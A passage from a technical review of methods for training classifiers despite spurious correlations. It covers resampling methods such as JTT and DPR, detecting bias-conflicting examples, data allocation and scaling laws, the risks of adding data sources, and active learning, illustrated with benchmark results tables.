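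So the green 0 counts about ten times as much as the red one. But with 111 aligned images for every conflicting one, as in the 1% version of Colored MNIST, the aligned images would still have about 11 times the total weight of the conflicting ones. The method can balance the two groups only if the biased model's loss on aligned images is extremely small compared with the debiased model's.

Nam and colleagues compared their method with group DRO, which used the true bias labels. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test images.

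| Dataset | Conflicting share | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 77.63 | 85.39 | 84.50 |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 62.29 | 80.48 | 76.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 50.34 | 74.01 | 71.33 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.34 | 63.39 | 59.67 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set | 5% | 45.24 | 59.95 | 53.15 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set | 1% | 22.72 | 41.37 | 32.11 |
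| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set | 0.5% | 17.93 | 31.66 | 29.26 |

The unlabelled method did better in every row. This does not mean that labels are useless, because group DRO also uses them differently from upsampling. A later study ran a fairer test by keeping the method of emphasising bias-conflicting examples the same and changing only the source of the labels.

### Just Train Twice and disagreement-based resampling

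Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed in 2021, is simpler. It has three steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a small number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model from the start, with each collected example repeated λ times.

The second model therefore minimises λ times the summed loss on the collected examples plus the summed loss on the rest. Training of the first model must stop after it learns the shortcut but before it memorises the conflicting examples. JTT doesn't need group labels for training, but Fazla and Hashemi list it among the methods that use them for validation.

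JTT makes a yes-or-no decision about each example. Disagreement Probability based Resampling (DPR), introduced by Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, uses a probability instead. It aims to minimise the larger of two average losses, one over all aligned examples and one over all conflicting examples. If the conflicting loss is always larger, this is the same as minimising the conflicting loss alone, so each example's weight should be proportional to the probability that it is conflicting. DPR estimates this from a biased model trained with generalised cross-entropy and draws example i with probability

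(1 − p_i) / Σ_j (1 − p_j),

where p_i is the probability that the biased model gives the correct label.

With a perfect biased model, DPR would draw only conflicting examples. In practice, the small values of 1 − p on aligned examples add up. If p were 0.99 for every aligned image in the 1% version of Colored MNIST and 0.1 for every conflicting one, the sampler would draw each conflicting image 90 times as often as an aligned one, but conflicting images would make up only 45% of draws.

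The second model starts from the biased model's weights, so that its loss is at first larger on bias-conflicting examples than on aligned ones, as the derivation assumes. The sampling probabilities then stay fixed, even if this order later reverses. Han and colleagues also apply random crops, rotations and colour changes to most of the image datasets, because they accept the 2021 finding that repetition without diversity does little to reduce bias.

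The table gives their results. The Colored MNIST figures are for unbiased test images, the BFFHQ figures are for bias-conflicting images only, and the last two columns show worst-group accuracy. Most of the baseline scores come from earlier papers.

| Method | Colored MNIST, 0.5% | Colored MNIST, 1% | Colored MNIST, 5% | BFFHQ, 0.5% | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.94 | 79.13 | 95.12 | 55.93 | 47.7 | 58.6 |
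| JTT | 85.84 | 95.07 | 96.56 | 56.13 | 81.5 | 69.3 |
| DPR | 97.52 | 98.40 | 98.62 | 76.80 | 88.9 | 70.9 |

With 1% conflicting digits, DPR beat ordinary training with 5%, so upsampling without bias labels made up for having one fifth as many conflicting examples. But part of the gain may come from the random colour changes, which alter the bias attribute itself. On CivilComments, DPR's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 92.1% for ordinary training.

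Resampling alone did no better than ordinary training on BFFHQ. When Han and colleagues removed the generalised cross-entropy loss, the augmentation and the biased starting point, accuracy on conflicting images was 54.60%. Adding back only the biased starting point gave 57.47%, adding back only the other two components gave 55.60%, and using all three gave 76.80%. Augmentation adds some variety to the 96 conflicting images, so the full method does more than upsample.

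Han and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the difference between the expected losses on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. One of its terms is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in the smaller group. They suggest that DPR reduces this term by upsampling conflicting examples. However, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent examples, and repeats of the same image are not independent. Upsampling the 491 images would therefore leave the term unchanged, while adding new images to reach 2,449 would cut it by a factor of 2.2.

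### Errors in detecting conflicting examples

When few examples are bias-conflicting, even a small error rate on aligned examples can produce more false positives than there are conflicting examples. If a detector finds all 491 conflicting images in the 1% version of Colored MNIST but also wrongly flags 1% of the 54,509 aligned ones, it adds about 545 false positives, and only 47% of the flagged images are conflicting. Drawing half of each batch from the flagged images would then make 24% of the batch conflicting instead of the intended 50%. With 0.5% conflicting images, the number of false positives would barely change, but they would outnumber the 249 conflicting images by more than two to one.

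False positives are also unlikely to be typical aligned images. The first model may misclassify a red 0 because the digit is badly drawn or mislabelled. Upsampling then repeats an example that is difficult or misleading for reasons unrelated to colour.

In *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured detection errors directly. Their first step trains two biased models side by side:

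- If both are confident in the correct label of an image, both learn from it.
- If neither is confident, they ignore it.
- If only one is confident, that model may have memorised a conflicting image, so it takes a step that increases its loss on the image and begins to forget it.

Each image's score is one minus the probability the two models assign to the correct label, averaged over both models and many points in training. Averaging over training avoids the need to choose the moment before memorisation begins. Images that score at least 0.8 count as bias-conflicting.

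On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, 99.8% of the images the method flagged were truly conflicting (precision), and it found 89.3% of the conflicting images (recall). On the first Corrupted CIFAR-10 set, precision fell from 96.3% with 5% conflicting images to 87.6% with 1% and 76.0% with 0.5%, while recall stayed between 92% and 95%. At 87.6% precision, the method wrongly flagged only about 0.13% of the aligned images. Detection was much harder on photographs of faces, with 79.1% precision and 50.0% recall on a version of CelebA with 1% conflicting images.

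A detector needs good recall as well as high precision, because one that flags only a few certain cases leaves the second model with very few examples to learn from. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST with 2% bias-conflicting images. They set several detectors to similar precision and emphasized the flagged images in the same way for each.

| How the first model scores images | Precision | Recall | Unbiased accuracy |
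|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.9% | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Early stopping, as in JTT | 96.4% | 2.2% | 58.9% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, as in Learning from Failure | 98.6% | 23.4% | 76.6% |
| The same, averaged over epochs | 98.9% | 45.7% | 86.3% |
| Two models, averaged over epochs | 99.9% | 84.8% | 89.5% |

Ordinary training scored 73.6%, so the first two detectors made the result worse. If the dataset has about 1,000 conflicting images, these detectors flagged roughly 8 and 22 of them, while the last detector flagged about 850. The results fit the earlier evidence that the number of distinct conflicting images matters, but the method also treated the missed images as aligned and reduced their weight. The second row also isn't a fair test of JTT as a whole, since JTT flags every misclassified example and can accept lower precision to find more of the conflicting ones.

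### Making the first model more biased

If the first (biased) model learns something about the intrinsic attribute, it makes fewer mistakes on conflicting examples, so the second (debiased) model gives them less weight. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, therefore removed conflicting images from the biased model's training data. They tested this in Learning from Failure by discarding the known conflicting images and training the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy, while the debiased model still trained on all the images.

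| Conflicting images kept for the first model | Aligned images kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.48 | 62.10 |
| 60% | 100% | 73.87 | 73.96 |
| 20% | 100% | 81.58 | 79.36 |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21 | 69.12 |

Discarding most of the bias-conflicting images raised accuracy by 23 points on Colored MNIST and 17 on BFFHQ. When bias-aligned images were discarded too, most of the gain disappeared on Colored MNIST and more than half of it on BFFHQ, because the first model had less data to learn the shortcut from.

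BiasEnsemble, a method for data in which the bias-conflicting examples are not labelled, trains five models for 1,000 steps each from different random starting points. It uses an image to train the biased model only if at least three of the five give the correct label a probability of 0.99 or more. Using several models helps because one may recognise gender by hairstyle and another by make-up.

With 1% bias-conflicting images, BiasEnsemble raised the accuracy of Learning from Failure from 76.81% to 81.17% on Colored MNIST and from 69.24% to 75.08% on BFFHQ. With 5% bias-conflicting images, the gain on Colored MNIST shrank to 0.39 points. On BFFHQ, also at 5%, Learning from Failure alone scored 79.80%, lower than ordinary training at 82.88%, and BiasEnsemble raised it to 85.48%.

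BiasEnsemble made large detection errors on the face dataset BFFHQ, discarding about 76% of the conflicting images and 7.8% of the aligned ones. In a set of 10,000 images with 1% conflicting, it would discard about 76 conflicting images and 770 aligned ones, so fewer than one in ten discarded images would be conflicting. Upsampling the discarded images would therefore mostly repeat aligned faces. BiasEnsemble uses the selection only to train the first model, which can be trained without those 770 aligned images. It then computes new weights for all the images, so a wrongly discarded face does not automatically get a high weight.

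### Labelled and unlabelled emphasis compared

The 2021 paper that varied pool size and sampling rate also tested Learning from Failure. With 1% conflicting images, Learning from Failure reached 61.89% on Colored MNIST, compared with 67.19% for upsampling known conflicting images to half of each batch. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the two methods were almost equal, at 33.07% and 33.08%. Labelling the conflicting images therefore seems to add about five points on Colored MNIST but nothing on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

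These figures come from different tables, though, and scores for near-identical ordinary training differed by about two points between them. Scores for Learning from Failure vary even more between papers. For Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images, Nam and colleagues reported 74.01%, Lee and colleagues 76.81% in the bias-amplification study, and Zhao and colleagues 80.3%. All three are higher than the 67.19% for upsampling with labels.

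The choice of stopping point explains some of this. The 80.3% is from the epoch with the best test accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues measured only 68.8% at the last epoch. On their version of CelebA, Learning from Failure fell from 84.4% at its best epoch to 61.0% at the last, ten points below ordinary training at the same stage.

Zhao and colleagues also provide the fairer test, running the same two methods of emphasis with true and with detected labels. One is ordinary upweighting. The other, gradient alignment, adjusts the balance in every batch. It multiplies the loss on aligned examples by

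r = Σ_conflicting (1 − p) / (γ · Σ_aligned (1 − p)),

where p is the current probability of the correct label and γ is a setting between 1.0 and 1.6 in the main experiments. As the network memorises its conflicting images, their p approaches one and r shrinks, so aligned images can't take over the training. With fixed weights, Zhao and colleagues observed exactly that takeover, and accuracy fell after a good start.

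The table gives unbiased accuracy at the last epoch. The versions of Waterbirds and CelebA have equal numbers of images in each class.

| Dataset | Conflicting share | Upweighting, true labels | Upweighting, detected labels | Gradient alignment, true labels | Gradient alignment, detected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 79.2 | 79.6 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set | 1% | 34.7 | 34.2 | 41.8 | 40.9 |
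| Waterbirds | 5% | 78.8 | 77.2 | 87.7 | 85.5 |
| CelebA | 1% | 82.8 | 80.5 | 91.8 | 87.4 |

Using true labels made almost no difference on the artificial datasets, where detection was accurate. It added about two points on Waterbirds and two to four on CelebA, where the detector missed half the conflicting images. Changing the method of emphasis added more, about 7 to 9 points in every row. A developer with a good detector may therefore gain more by preventing collapse in long training than by labelling the data.

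Gradient alignment also held up better when conflicting images were extremely scarce.

| Conflicting images in Colored MNIST | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 32.8 | 56.0 | 68.0 |
| 60 | 18.3 | 27.3 | 60.0 |
| 30 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 53.9 |

With only three conflicting images per digit on average, gradient alignment reached 53.9%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The rows have the names that Zhao and colleagues use for the versions with true labels, so these results probably don't show that a detector could find 30 images among tens of thousands. Even with the better method, accuracy fell by 14 points when the number of conflicting images dropped from 180 to 30.

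### Selecting by core and spurious difficulty

A high loss can mean that an image has an unusual background or that its subject is hard to recognise. Fazla and Hashemi's 2026 method scores these two kinds of difficulty separately and uses the scores to choose a small training set for an ordinary model.

The first of its two scoring models learns the shortcut. After each epoch, every example gets the weight exp(−loss/median loss), so an example with the median loss has a weight of 0.37 and one with ten times that loss has almost none. The second model learns what the shortcut can't explain, because training adds the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the second model's outputs. If the first model gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.99, that class starts with an advantage of 4.6 and the second model has little left to learn from the image. On a conflicting image,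 the correct class may start with a disadvantage of 4.6, and the second model has to use the core feature to overcome it.

An example's spurious and core scores are its average losses over the epochs in the first and second models. Fazla and Hashemi chose average loss because earlier work had linked it to memorisation, measured by how much a prediction on an example depends on having trained on it. The selection then works as follows:

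1. Divide the examples into two clusters by their losses in the first model.
2. Draw at random from the high-loss cluster until the subset is full or the cluster runs out.
3. Fill any remaining places from the low-loss cluster. For a small subset, sort these examples into bins by core score and draw from every bin. For a larger one, take those with the lowest core scores.

The table compares the worst-group accuracy of models trained on all the data with that of models trained on a tenth of it. MetaShift and UrbanCars are two more image datasets with known shortcuts.

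| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, classes weighted equally | 81.15 | 56.61 | 73.15 | 66.00 |
| Random tenth | 62.15 | 1.82 | 65.97 | 51.07 |
| Random tenth with balanced groups, using labels | 92.67 | 71.68 | 70.14 | 84.00 |
| Tenth chosen by difficulty and image similarity | 90.39 | 28.18 | 78.01 | 58.40 |
| Tenth chosen by core and spurious scores | 91.91 | 83.37 | 79.40 | 84.27 |

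Training on the selected tenth of the data beat training on the full dataset on all four datasets, without group labels. The gain on Waterbirds was 10.76 points by these scores, although the paper's text gives 11.33 in one place and 10.44 in another. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.97% to 92.83%. The final model trains on only a tenth of the data, but both scoring models require all of it.

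The method selects conflicting examples because they are rare. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, so if the clustering were perfect, the subset would include all 240 conflicting images, however similar some were, and the other half would be aligned images. If the high-loss cluster were larger than the subset, the method would choose from it at random. The bins add variety only among aligned examples, and only in difficulty. Two images of birds can be equally hard to recognise because they are nearly identical, or for entirely different reasons.

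On Waterbirds, a random subset with balanced groups did slightly better than the selected subset, so balance could account for the whole gain. On MetaShift, the selected subset did nine points better than the balanced one, which suggests that the choice of examples within groups can matter too. The comparison doesn't show that the bins caused this difference, because the two subsets may also have contained different numbers of examples from each group.

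Choosing varied examples without labels is difficult because the shortcut also affects measures of similarity. Fazla and Hashemi paired similar Waterbirds images using features from a trained ResNet-50 and from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Both sets of features matched images mainly by background, even when the birds were very different. A method that used these features to select dissimilar images could therefore pick varied backgrounds but similar birds. The method in the fourth row of the table used CLIP features in this way. It came close to the best result on Waterbirds and MetaShift but was far below it on coloured digits and UrbanCars.

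## What collecting more bias-conflicting examples adds, and how to find them

The methods described so far weight, repeat or select examples the developer already has. Developers can also collect new bias-conflicting examples, but these are rare and take time and money to find. Whether collecting them is worthwhile depends on how quickly errors fall as more are added.

### Large weights make a noisy estimate

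Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, treat the make-up of the training set as something the developer chooses, like the loss function. They call the share of the training set that comes from group g its allocation, α_g. If every example in group g has weight w_g, the weighted average loss of a fixed classifier has the expected value

Σ_g α_g · w_g · (expected loss in group g).

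Only the product of allocation and weight matters here. To make conflicting examples count for half of the loss, a developer can put large weights on a few of them or small weights on many. The two choices differ in how noisy the average is. Its variance is

(1/n) Σ_g α_g · w_g² · V_g,

where n is the number of training examples and V_g is the variance of the loss within group g. The weight is squared and the allocation is not, so a heavily weighted small group adds more noise than a lightly weighted large one.

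The table applies this formula to 55,000 images, the size of Colored MNIST, under the assumptions that the loss varies equally within the aligned and conflicting groups (V_g = V) and that each group counts for half of the total.

| Conflicting images | Weight on each | Variance of the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 491 | 56 | 28.3 V/n |
| 2,449 | 11 | 5.9 V/n |
| 27,500 | 1 | 1.0 V/n |

Going from 491 to 2,449 conflicting images cuts the variance by a factor of 4.8.

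Proposition 1 in the paper generalises this. For any fixed classifier, the least noisy combination of group sizes and weights has weights inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the loss in each group. With any other weights, collecting the same total number of examples, but more from the groups whose weights were too high, can give the same expected loss with lower variance. If the loss varies equally in all groups, it is best to collect examples in the desired proportions and weight them equally.

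The proposition is about estimating a fixed classifier's loss and does not cover memorisation, so the noise in the table is only part of the problem with a small pool.

### A scaling law for group size

Rolf and colleagues also propose a formula for how the error in a group depends on the amount of data:

risk_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g.

The symbols have these meanings:

- risk_g is the expected loss on new examples from group g.
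- n_g is the number of independently drawn training examples from that group, so repeats do not count.
- n is the number of training examples from all groups together.
- σ_g² sets the size of the error that only the group's own examples reduce.
- τ_g² sets the size of the error that examples from any group reduce.
- p and q are positive exponents that determine how quickly these two errors fall.
- δ_g is the error that remains with unlimited data.

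A simple case shows why there are separate terms. Suppose output is a linear function of input in two groups, with the same slope but different intercepts. Examples from both groups help to estimate the slope, but only a group's own examples help to estimate its intercept. Estimating the intercept adds an error proportional to 1/n_g, so p is 1.

If p is 0.5, increasing the number of distinct conflicting examples from 491 to 2,449 divides the first term by √(2,449/491), or about 2.2, the same factor as in the bound for DPR described earlier. Upsampling leaves n_g at 491, though it may still lower the error because σ_g² depends on the training method. The value 0.5 is illustrative, since Rolf and colleagues did not fit the law to Colored MNIST.

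They fitted it to five other datasets, with separate exponents for each group. The last column below shows how the first term would change, given the fitted exponents, if a group had five times as many examples.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Fitted p | First term divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | whether an object moves by air or land | animals; vehicles | 0.47; 0.54 | 2.1; 2.4 |
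| ISIC | whether a skin lesion is malignant | patients 55 and over; under 55 | 0.20; 0.13 | 1.4; 1.2 |
| Goodreads | rating given in a book review | history; fantasy | 0.07; 0.02 | 1.1; 1.0 |
| Mooc | whether a student earned a certificate | up to secondary education; beyond it | 0.14; 0.07 | 1.3; 1.1 |
| Adult | whether income exceeds $50,000 | women; men | 0.02; 0.21 | 1.0; 1.4 |

An exponent near 0.5 fits only CIFAR-4, a set of small photographs of birds, cars, horses and planes. For the three datasets without images, the total number of examples mattered more than the number from the group itself. The estimates are also unstable. For fantasy reviews, the fitted σ is 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading such values literally.

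The law also leaves out shortcuts, the main problem in a biased dataset. Rolf and colleagues built CIFAR-4 with the same balance of classes in both groups, so a network could not use "animal" as a shortcut for "air". In the formula, adding examples from any group can only lower the error or leave it unchanged, but extra bias-aligned examples can strengthen a shortcut and raise the error on conflicting ones. For biased data, the law therefore probably understates how much better it is to collect conflicting examples than aligned ones.

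A second result in the paper is that even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should over-represent a small group. If p is the same for every group, each group's best share of the training data is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the population. With p = 0.5 and equal values of σ_g², a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data.

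### Better allocation compared with reweighting

Rolf and colleagues tested allocation directly by fixing the size of the training set and varying each group's share from none to all. At each share, they compared ordinary training with reweighting. On the two image datasets, they reweighted by upsampling and also tried group DRO.

Reweighting helped most when one group was almost absent. Its advantage over ordinary training shrank as the allocation approached the best one, and reweighting a badly allocated set helped less than starting with a well-allocated one. On CIFAR-4 and ISIC, group DRO reduced the groups' losses more than upsampling did. Weighting the loss made little difference on Mooc and Adult, where the models were random forests, and it raised the loss on Goodreads.

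Average loss was a poor guide to allocation. On CIFAR-4, it rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Between those limits, it stayed nearly flat while each group's loss changed considerably. A developer can therefore often choose an allocation that favours the worst group without raising the average loss much.

A developer could choose the allocation in advance by fitting the scaling law to a small pilot sample. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with 2,500 Goodreads reviews from each of the two genres. They used the fitted law to find the allocation with the lowest forecast loss for the worse-performing genre, then drew a new training set of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. Averaged over ten trials, this method gave a lower worst-group loss than sampling the genres equally or in proportion to the population, and it did not raise the average loss.

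The recommendations varied widely between pilot samples. The recommended share ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for 40,000 reviews. Such forecasts are too uncertain to settle a large purchase, although they might guide the next small batch. A pilot this large is also expensive when the group is rare. If conflicting examples make up 1% of the available data, finding 2,500 of them takes about 250,000 random draws.

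### Whether to "just collect more data"

Idrissi and colleagues question the advice to "just collect more data" for improving worst-group accuracy, because subsampling worked so well in their experiments. Their results are a reason to doubt the value of more aligned examples, but not the value of more conflicting ones.

On Waterbirds, subsampling to 56 images per group discards 4,571 of the 4,795 training images, and 4,443 of those are aligned. If a developer collected another 1,000 landbirds on land, subsampling would discard 1,000 more images. If the developer collected 128 more waterbirds on land, that group would match the 184 landbirds on water, and the balanced set would grow from 224 images to 736. Each new image in the smallest group lets the developer keep three others that subsampling would have discarded.

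Collecting examples at random, in the dataset's existing proportions, can help but is inefficient. Doubling Waterbirds this way would add about 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. That would double the balanced set, but subsampling would discard about 95% of the new photographs.

Idrissi and colleagues did not enlarge the smallest group, so these figures show only how their method would use new data. The 2022 study of undersampling described earlier added only rare examples, and its results are consistent with these figures.

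### When an additional source hurts

New examples often come from a new source, such as another hospital, and the source can itself become a bias attribute. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this on four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 chest X-rays each. They trained networks to detect nine labels, first on one collection and then on that collection plus a second. Both times they tested on images from both collections and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease in each collection.

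The second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though it should have helped because it came from the same source as half of the test set.

The harm comes from differences in how common a disease is. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of the X-rays in the MIMIC collection, compared with 1.31% in the NIH collection. When the two are combined, MIMIC supplies 68% of the images but about 92% of the pneumonia cases, so a network can use the source of an image as a clue to the diagnosis. The conflicting examples are MIMIC patients without pneumonia and NIH patients with it. Only about 1,500 of the 356,000 examples are NIH patients with pneumonia.

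Compton and colleagues found that networks can easily recognise which collection an image came from. One network used a central patch of 8 × 8 pixels to distinguish MIMIC and a second collection from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, adding the second collection raised accuracy on aligned images and lowered it on conflicting ones, which is the pattern a shortcut would produce. The harm also tended to be greater when the disease was rarer in the added collection than in the original.

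Compton and colleagues removed much of the harm by discarding healthy patients from the collection with less disease until the disease was equally common in both.

| Training data from two collections | Comparisons in which worst-group accuracy was lower than with one |
|---|---|
| All images | 43% |
| Reduced to the size of the single collection | 51% |
| Equal disease rates | 27% |
| Equal disease rates, same size as the single collection | 16% |

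The first two rows show that some of the benefit of a second source comes simply from having more images. In 26 of the 61 comparisons in which the second collection had helped, balancing gave a worse result than using all the images, probably because it discarded data.

The median worst-group accuracy was only 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia, so many of these comparisons are between two poor classifiers. Compton and colleagues also chose when to stop training without using group labels. The benchmarks in an earlier section suggest that this can lower accuracy by many points, so better tuning might have avoided some of the losses. Still, adding data almost always helped with enlarged hearts and often hurt with pneumonia, although both diseases varied in frequency between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network depends more on the source when the disease is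 hard to see.

Rolf and colleagues found a similar case in ISIC, which combines several studies of skin lesions. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images and included only benign lesions. Leaving it out improved detection of malignant lesions in the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Anything distinctive about SONIC's photographs would therefore predict a benign lesion, but the experiment did not test whether the network used such a clue.

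Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe adding data as a trade-off between the size of the training set and its distance from the target data, on which the model will run. In their simplest example, the distance of a combined dataset is the average of its parts' distances, weighted by size. Adding 9,000 examples at a distance of 0.5 to 1,000 at a distance of 0.1 gives 10,000 at a distance of 0.46. They note that real distance measures do not average this simply, but prove that the overall distance still increases if the new source is far enough from the target data. They therefore recommend estimating each source's distance from a small sample and adding the closest sources first.

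Choosing sources by distance alone would not have prevented the losses in the X-ray experiment, because the added collection brought the training data closer to the test data. For debiasing, the choice of target also matters, because if a developer measures distance from a target in which most waterbirds are on water, the closest source will have the same bias.

Collecting conflicting examples can create the same problem on a smaller scale. If all the new photographs of waterbirds on land come from one forest camera, a network can learn to recognise the camera instead of the bird. Collecting landbirds from the same camera would break the link between camera and label, much as equal disease rates did for the hospitals.

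### The cost of searching

Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Representation Bias in Data* that random sampling does not solve the shortage when a group is rare in the population itself. At a natural rate of 1%, finding 1,000 conflicting examples takes about 100,000 random draws. Enlarging Colored MNIST's 1% pool of conflicting examples to the size of its 5% pool requires 1,958 more, or about 196,000 draws at the same rate. Someone also has to identify each image's class and bias attribute to know whether it is conflicting.

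Obtaining images and labelling them are separate work, and most search methods reduce only the labelling. The table shows the work needed to find 1,000 conflicting examples when they naturally make up 1% of images. The second row is for a hypothetical detector that finds 90% of the conflicting images, where half of the images it flags are conflicting.

| Method | Images to obtain | Images to label |
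|---|---|---|
| Label everything | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Label only what a detector flags | 111,000 | 2,000 |
| Collect conflicting examples directly | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The detector cuts labelling by 98% but needs slightly more images, because it misses some conflicting ones. It is a good choice when unlabelled images are plentiful, as on the web, but less useful when each image requires a scan or a field trip. Direct collection is possible only if the developer knows the bias attribute and can find or stage the unusual combination, for instance by photographing waterbirds in a forest.

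The price per image can mislead a developer who is choosing between sources. What matters is

(cost of obtaining an image + cost of labelling it) / share of images that are conflicting.

Suppose labelling costs 4 cents per image. A general archive charges 1 cent per image, and 1% of its images are bias-conflicting, so each conflicting example costs $5. A specialist collection charges 50 cents per image, but 40% of its images are conflicting, so each conflicting example costs $1.35. Labelling a small sample from each source can provide an estimate of its conflicting share. The calculation does not account for duplicates or for shortcuts that the source introduces. Shen and colleagues cite Tae and Whang (2021), who study the related problem of selectively acquiring data from a fixed set of sources while maintaining accuracy and fairness.

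### Sampling from the worst-performing group

If a developer can request examples by group, the model's errors can determine which group to request next. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose the following procedure:

1. Measure the model's loss for each group on a fixed comparison set.
2. Draw a new labelled example from the group with the highest loss.
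3. Use it to update the model by one step of gradient descent.
4. Repeat, and return the average of all the models along the way.

For convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, they prove that the expected worst-group loss is at most

(lowest achievable worst-group loss) + W·L/√T + 2R.

T is the number of updates, and W and L are constants that describe the range of the model's parameters and the steepness of the loss. R bounds the gap between a group's loss on the comparison set and its true loss. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the second term but does not reduce R, which depends mainly on the size of the smallest comparison set. A developer therefore needs enough rare examples to measure the group's loss, and new ones for training.

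Abernethy and colleagues also analyse a version that redraws existing examples instead of collecting new ones, which makes it a form of upsampling. Training converges at the same rate, but the guarantee covers only the loss on the existing examples.

In one experiment, the researchers used about 100,000 hospital records to predict whether diabetes patients would be readmitted. They split the records equally among training, validation and testing, and grouped patients by age range. Compared with ordinary training, their procedure lowered the loss and error rate for the two oldest age groups in the test data. It also improved a small neural network's performance on the worst group, although the proof does not cover neural networks. The records already existed, so the experiment did not measure how hard recruiting more patients from these groups would be.

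The procedure can waste effort on a group whose loss may stay the highest for reasons that more data cannot fix, such as wrong labels. To limit this, Abernethy and colleagues suggest sampling from the whole population some of the time. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) sets out a similar problem, in which an algorithm with a fixed sampling budget has to identify the harder groups and sample more from them. Both approaches require the developer to know the groups beforehand and be able to sample from each one.

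### Active learning with pretrained models

Active learning needs less prior knowledge. A model selects examples from a large unlabelled set, a person labels them, and the model trains again with the new labels. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) chose the examples for which the model's most likely answer had the lowest probability. A model that has learned to use both the bird and the background should give its top answer a lower probability when the two point to different labels.

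The Waterbirds experiment started with 40 labelled images and added 320 more, five at a time. About 5% of the images in the unlabelled set had unusual backgrounds, so 320 random choices would include about 16 of them, and active learning selected far more. It raised average accuracy on a balanced validation set by 11 points over random selection, mostly through a 25-point gain on birds with unusual backgrounds.

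The table shows the results on all four datasets. The last column gives how many times more labels random selection needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Dataset | Task | Labels acquired | Gain in accuracy | Label saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird or waterbird | 320 | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam | species in wildlife camera photographs | 1,456 | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson | whether a photograph contains a person | 320 | 2 points | 1.6 times |
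| Amazon | star rating of a review | 90 | 1 point | 1.3 times |

The saving was much larger on Waterbirds, the only dataset with artificially pasted backgrounds, than on the other datasets. Treeperson has a comparable shortcut in real photographs, since 91% of its training images with people contain buildings and 91% of those without people contain trees. The saving on Treeperson was only 1.6-fold, and a developer with real photographs would probably see a saving closer to that.

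The benefit on Waterbirds grew as the share of images with unusual backgrounds fell from half to 5%. This is encouraging, because random search has to check the most images when conflicting examples are scarce. But the test did not go below 5%, and some of the datasets described earlier have only 0.5% or 1% conflicting examples. At those rates, a small random starting set might contain none, and the model could misclassify them with high rather than low confidence.

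In these experiments, active learning helped only pretrained networks. It gave no benefit or made the results worse when networks started from random weights. On Waterbirds, a network without pretraining selected too many images with water in the background, whichever bird they showed. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the bird and the background easier to separate with a linear classifier, but their measurements support this only weakly. A linear classifier identified the correct combination of bird and background 40% of the time from the pretrained network's features and 31% from the untrained network's, compared with 25% for guessing.

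Even pretrained networks did no better than random selection on tumour tissue images and satellite photographs, which differ greatly from the everyday photographs used in pretraining.

Other studies report smaller savings on ordinary image datasets without a deliberate shortcut. In *Plex* (2022), selecting the examples with the smallest gap between a pretrained model's two most likely answers required roughly 20% to 30% fewer labels than random selection. *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) reports that using a pretrained network made an older selection method worse at most sample sizes on uncorrupted CIFAR-10. However, that test used the selected images to train a different network from random weights, and examples on which one network's predictions are uncertain may not be the most useful for training another.

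Active learning requires no group labels or guess about the bias attribute, so it is the best of these methods for finding an unknown shortcut. Tamkin and colleagues also avoided needing a validation set by stopping each round when the training loss fell to 0.1% of its initial value. In a smaller test on Waterbirds, with 32 starting images and 64 acquired ones, this rule gave an average accuracy of 85.6% with active learning and 69.9% with random selection. Stopping by validation accuracy gave 83.6% and 69.1%, respectively.

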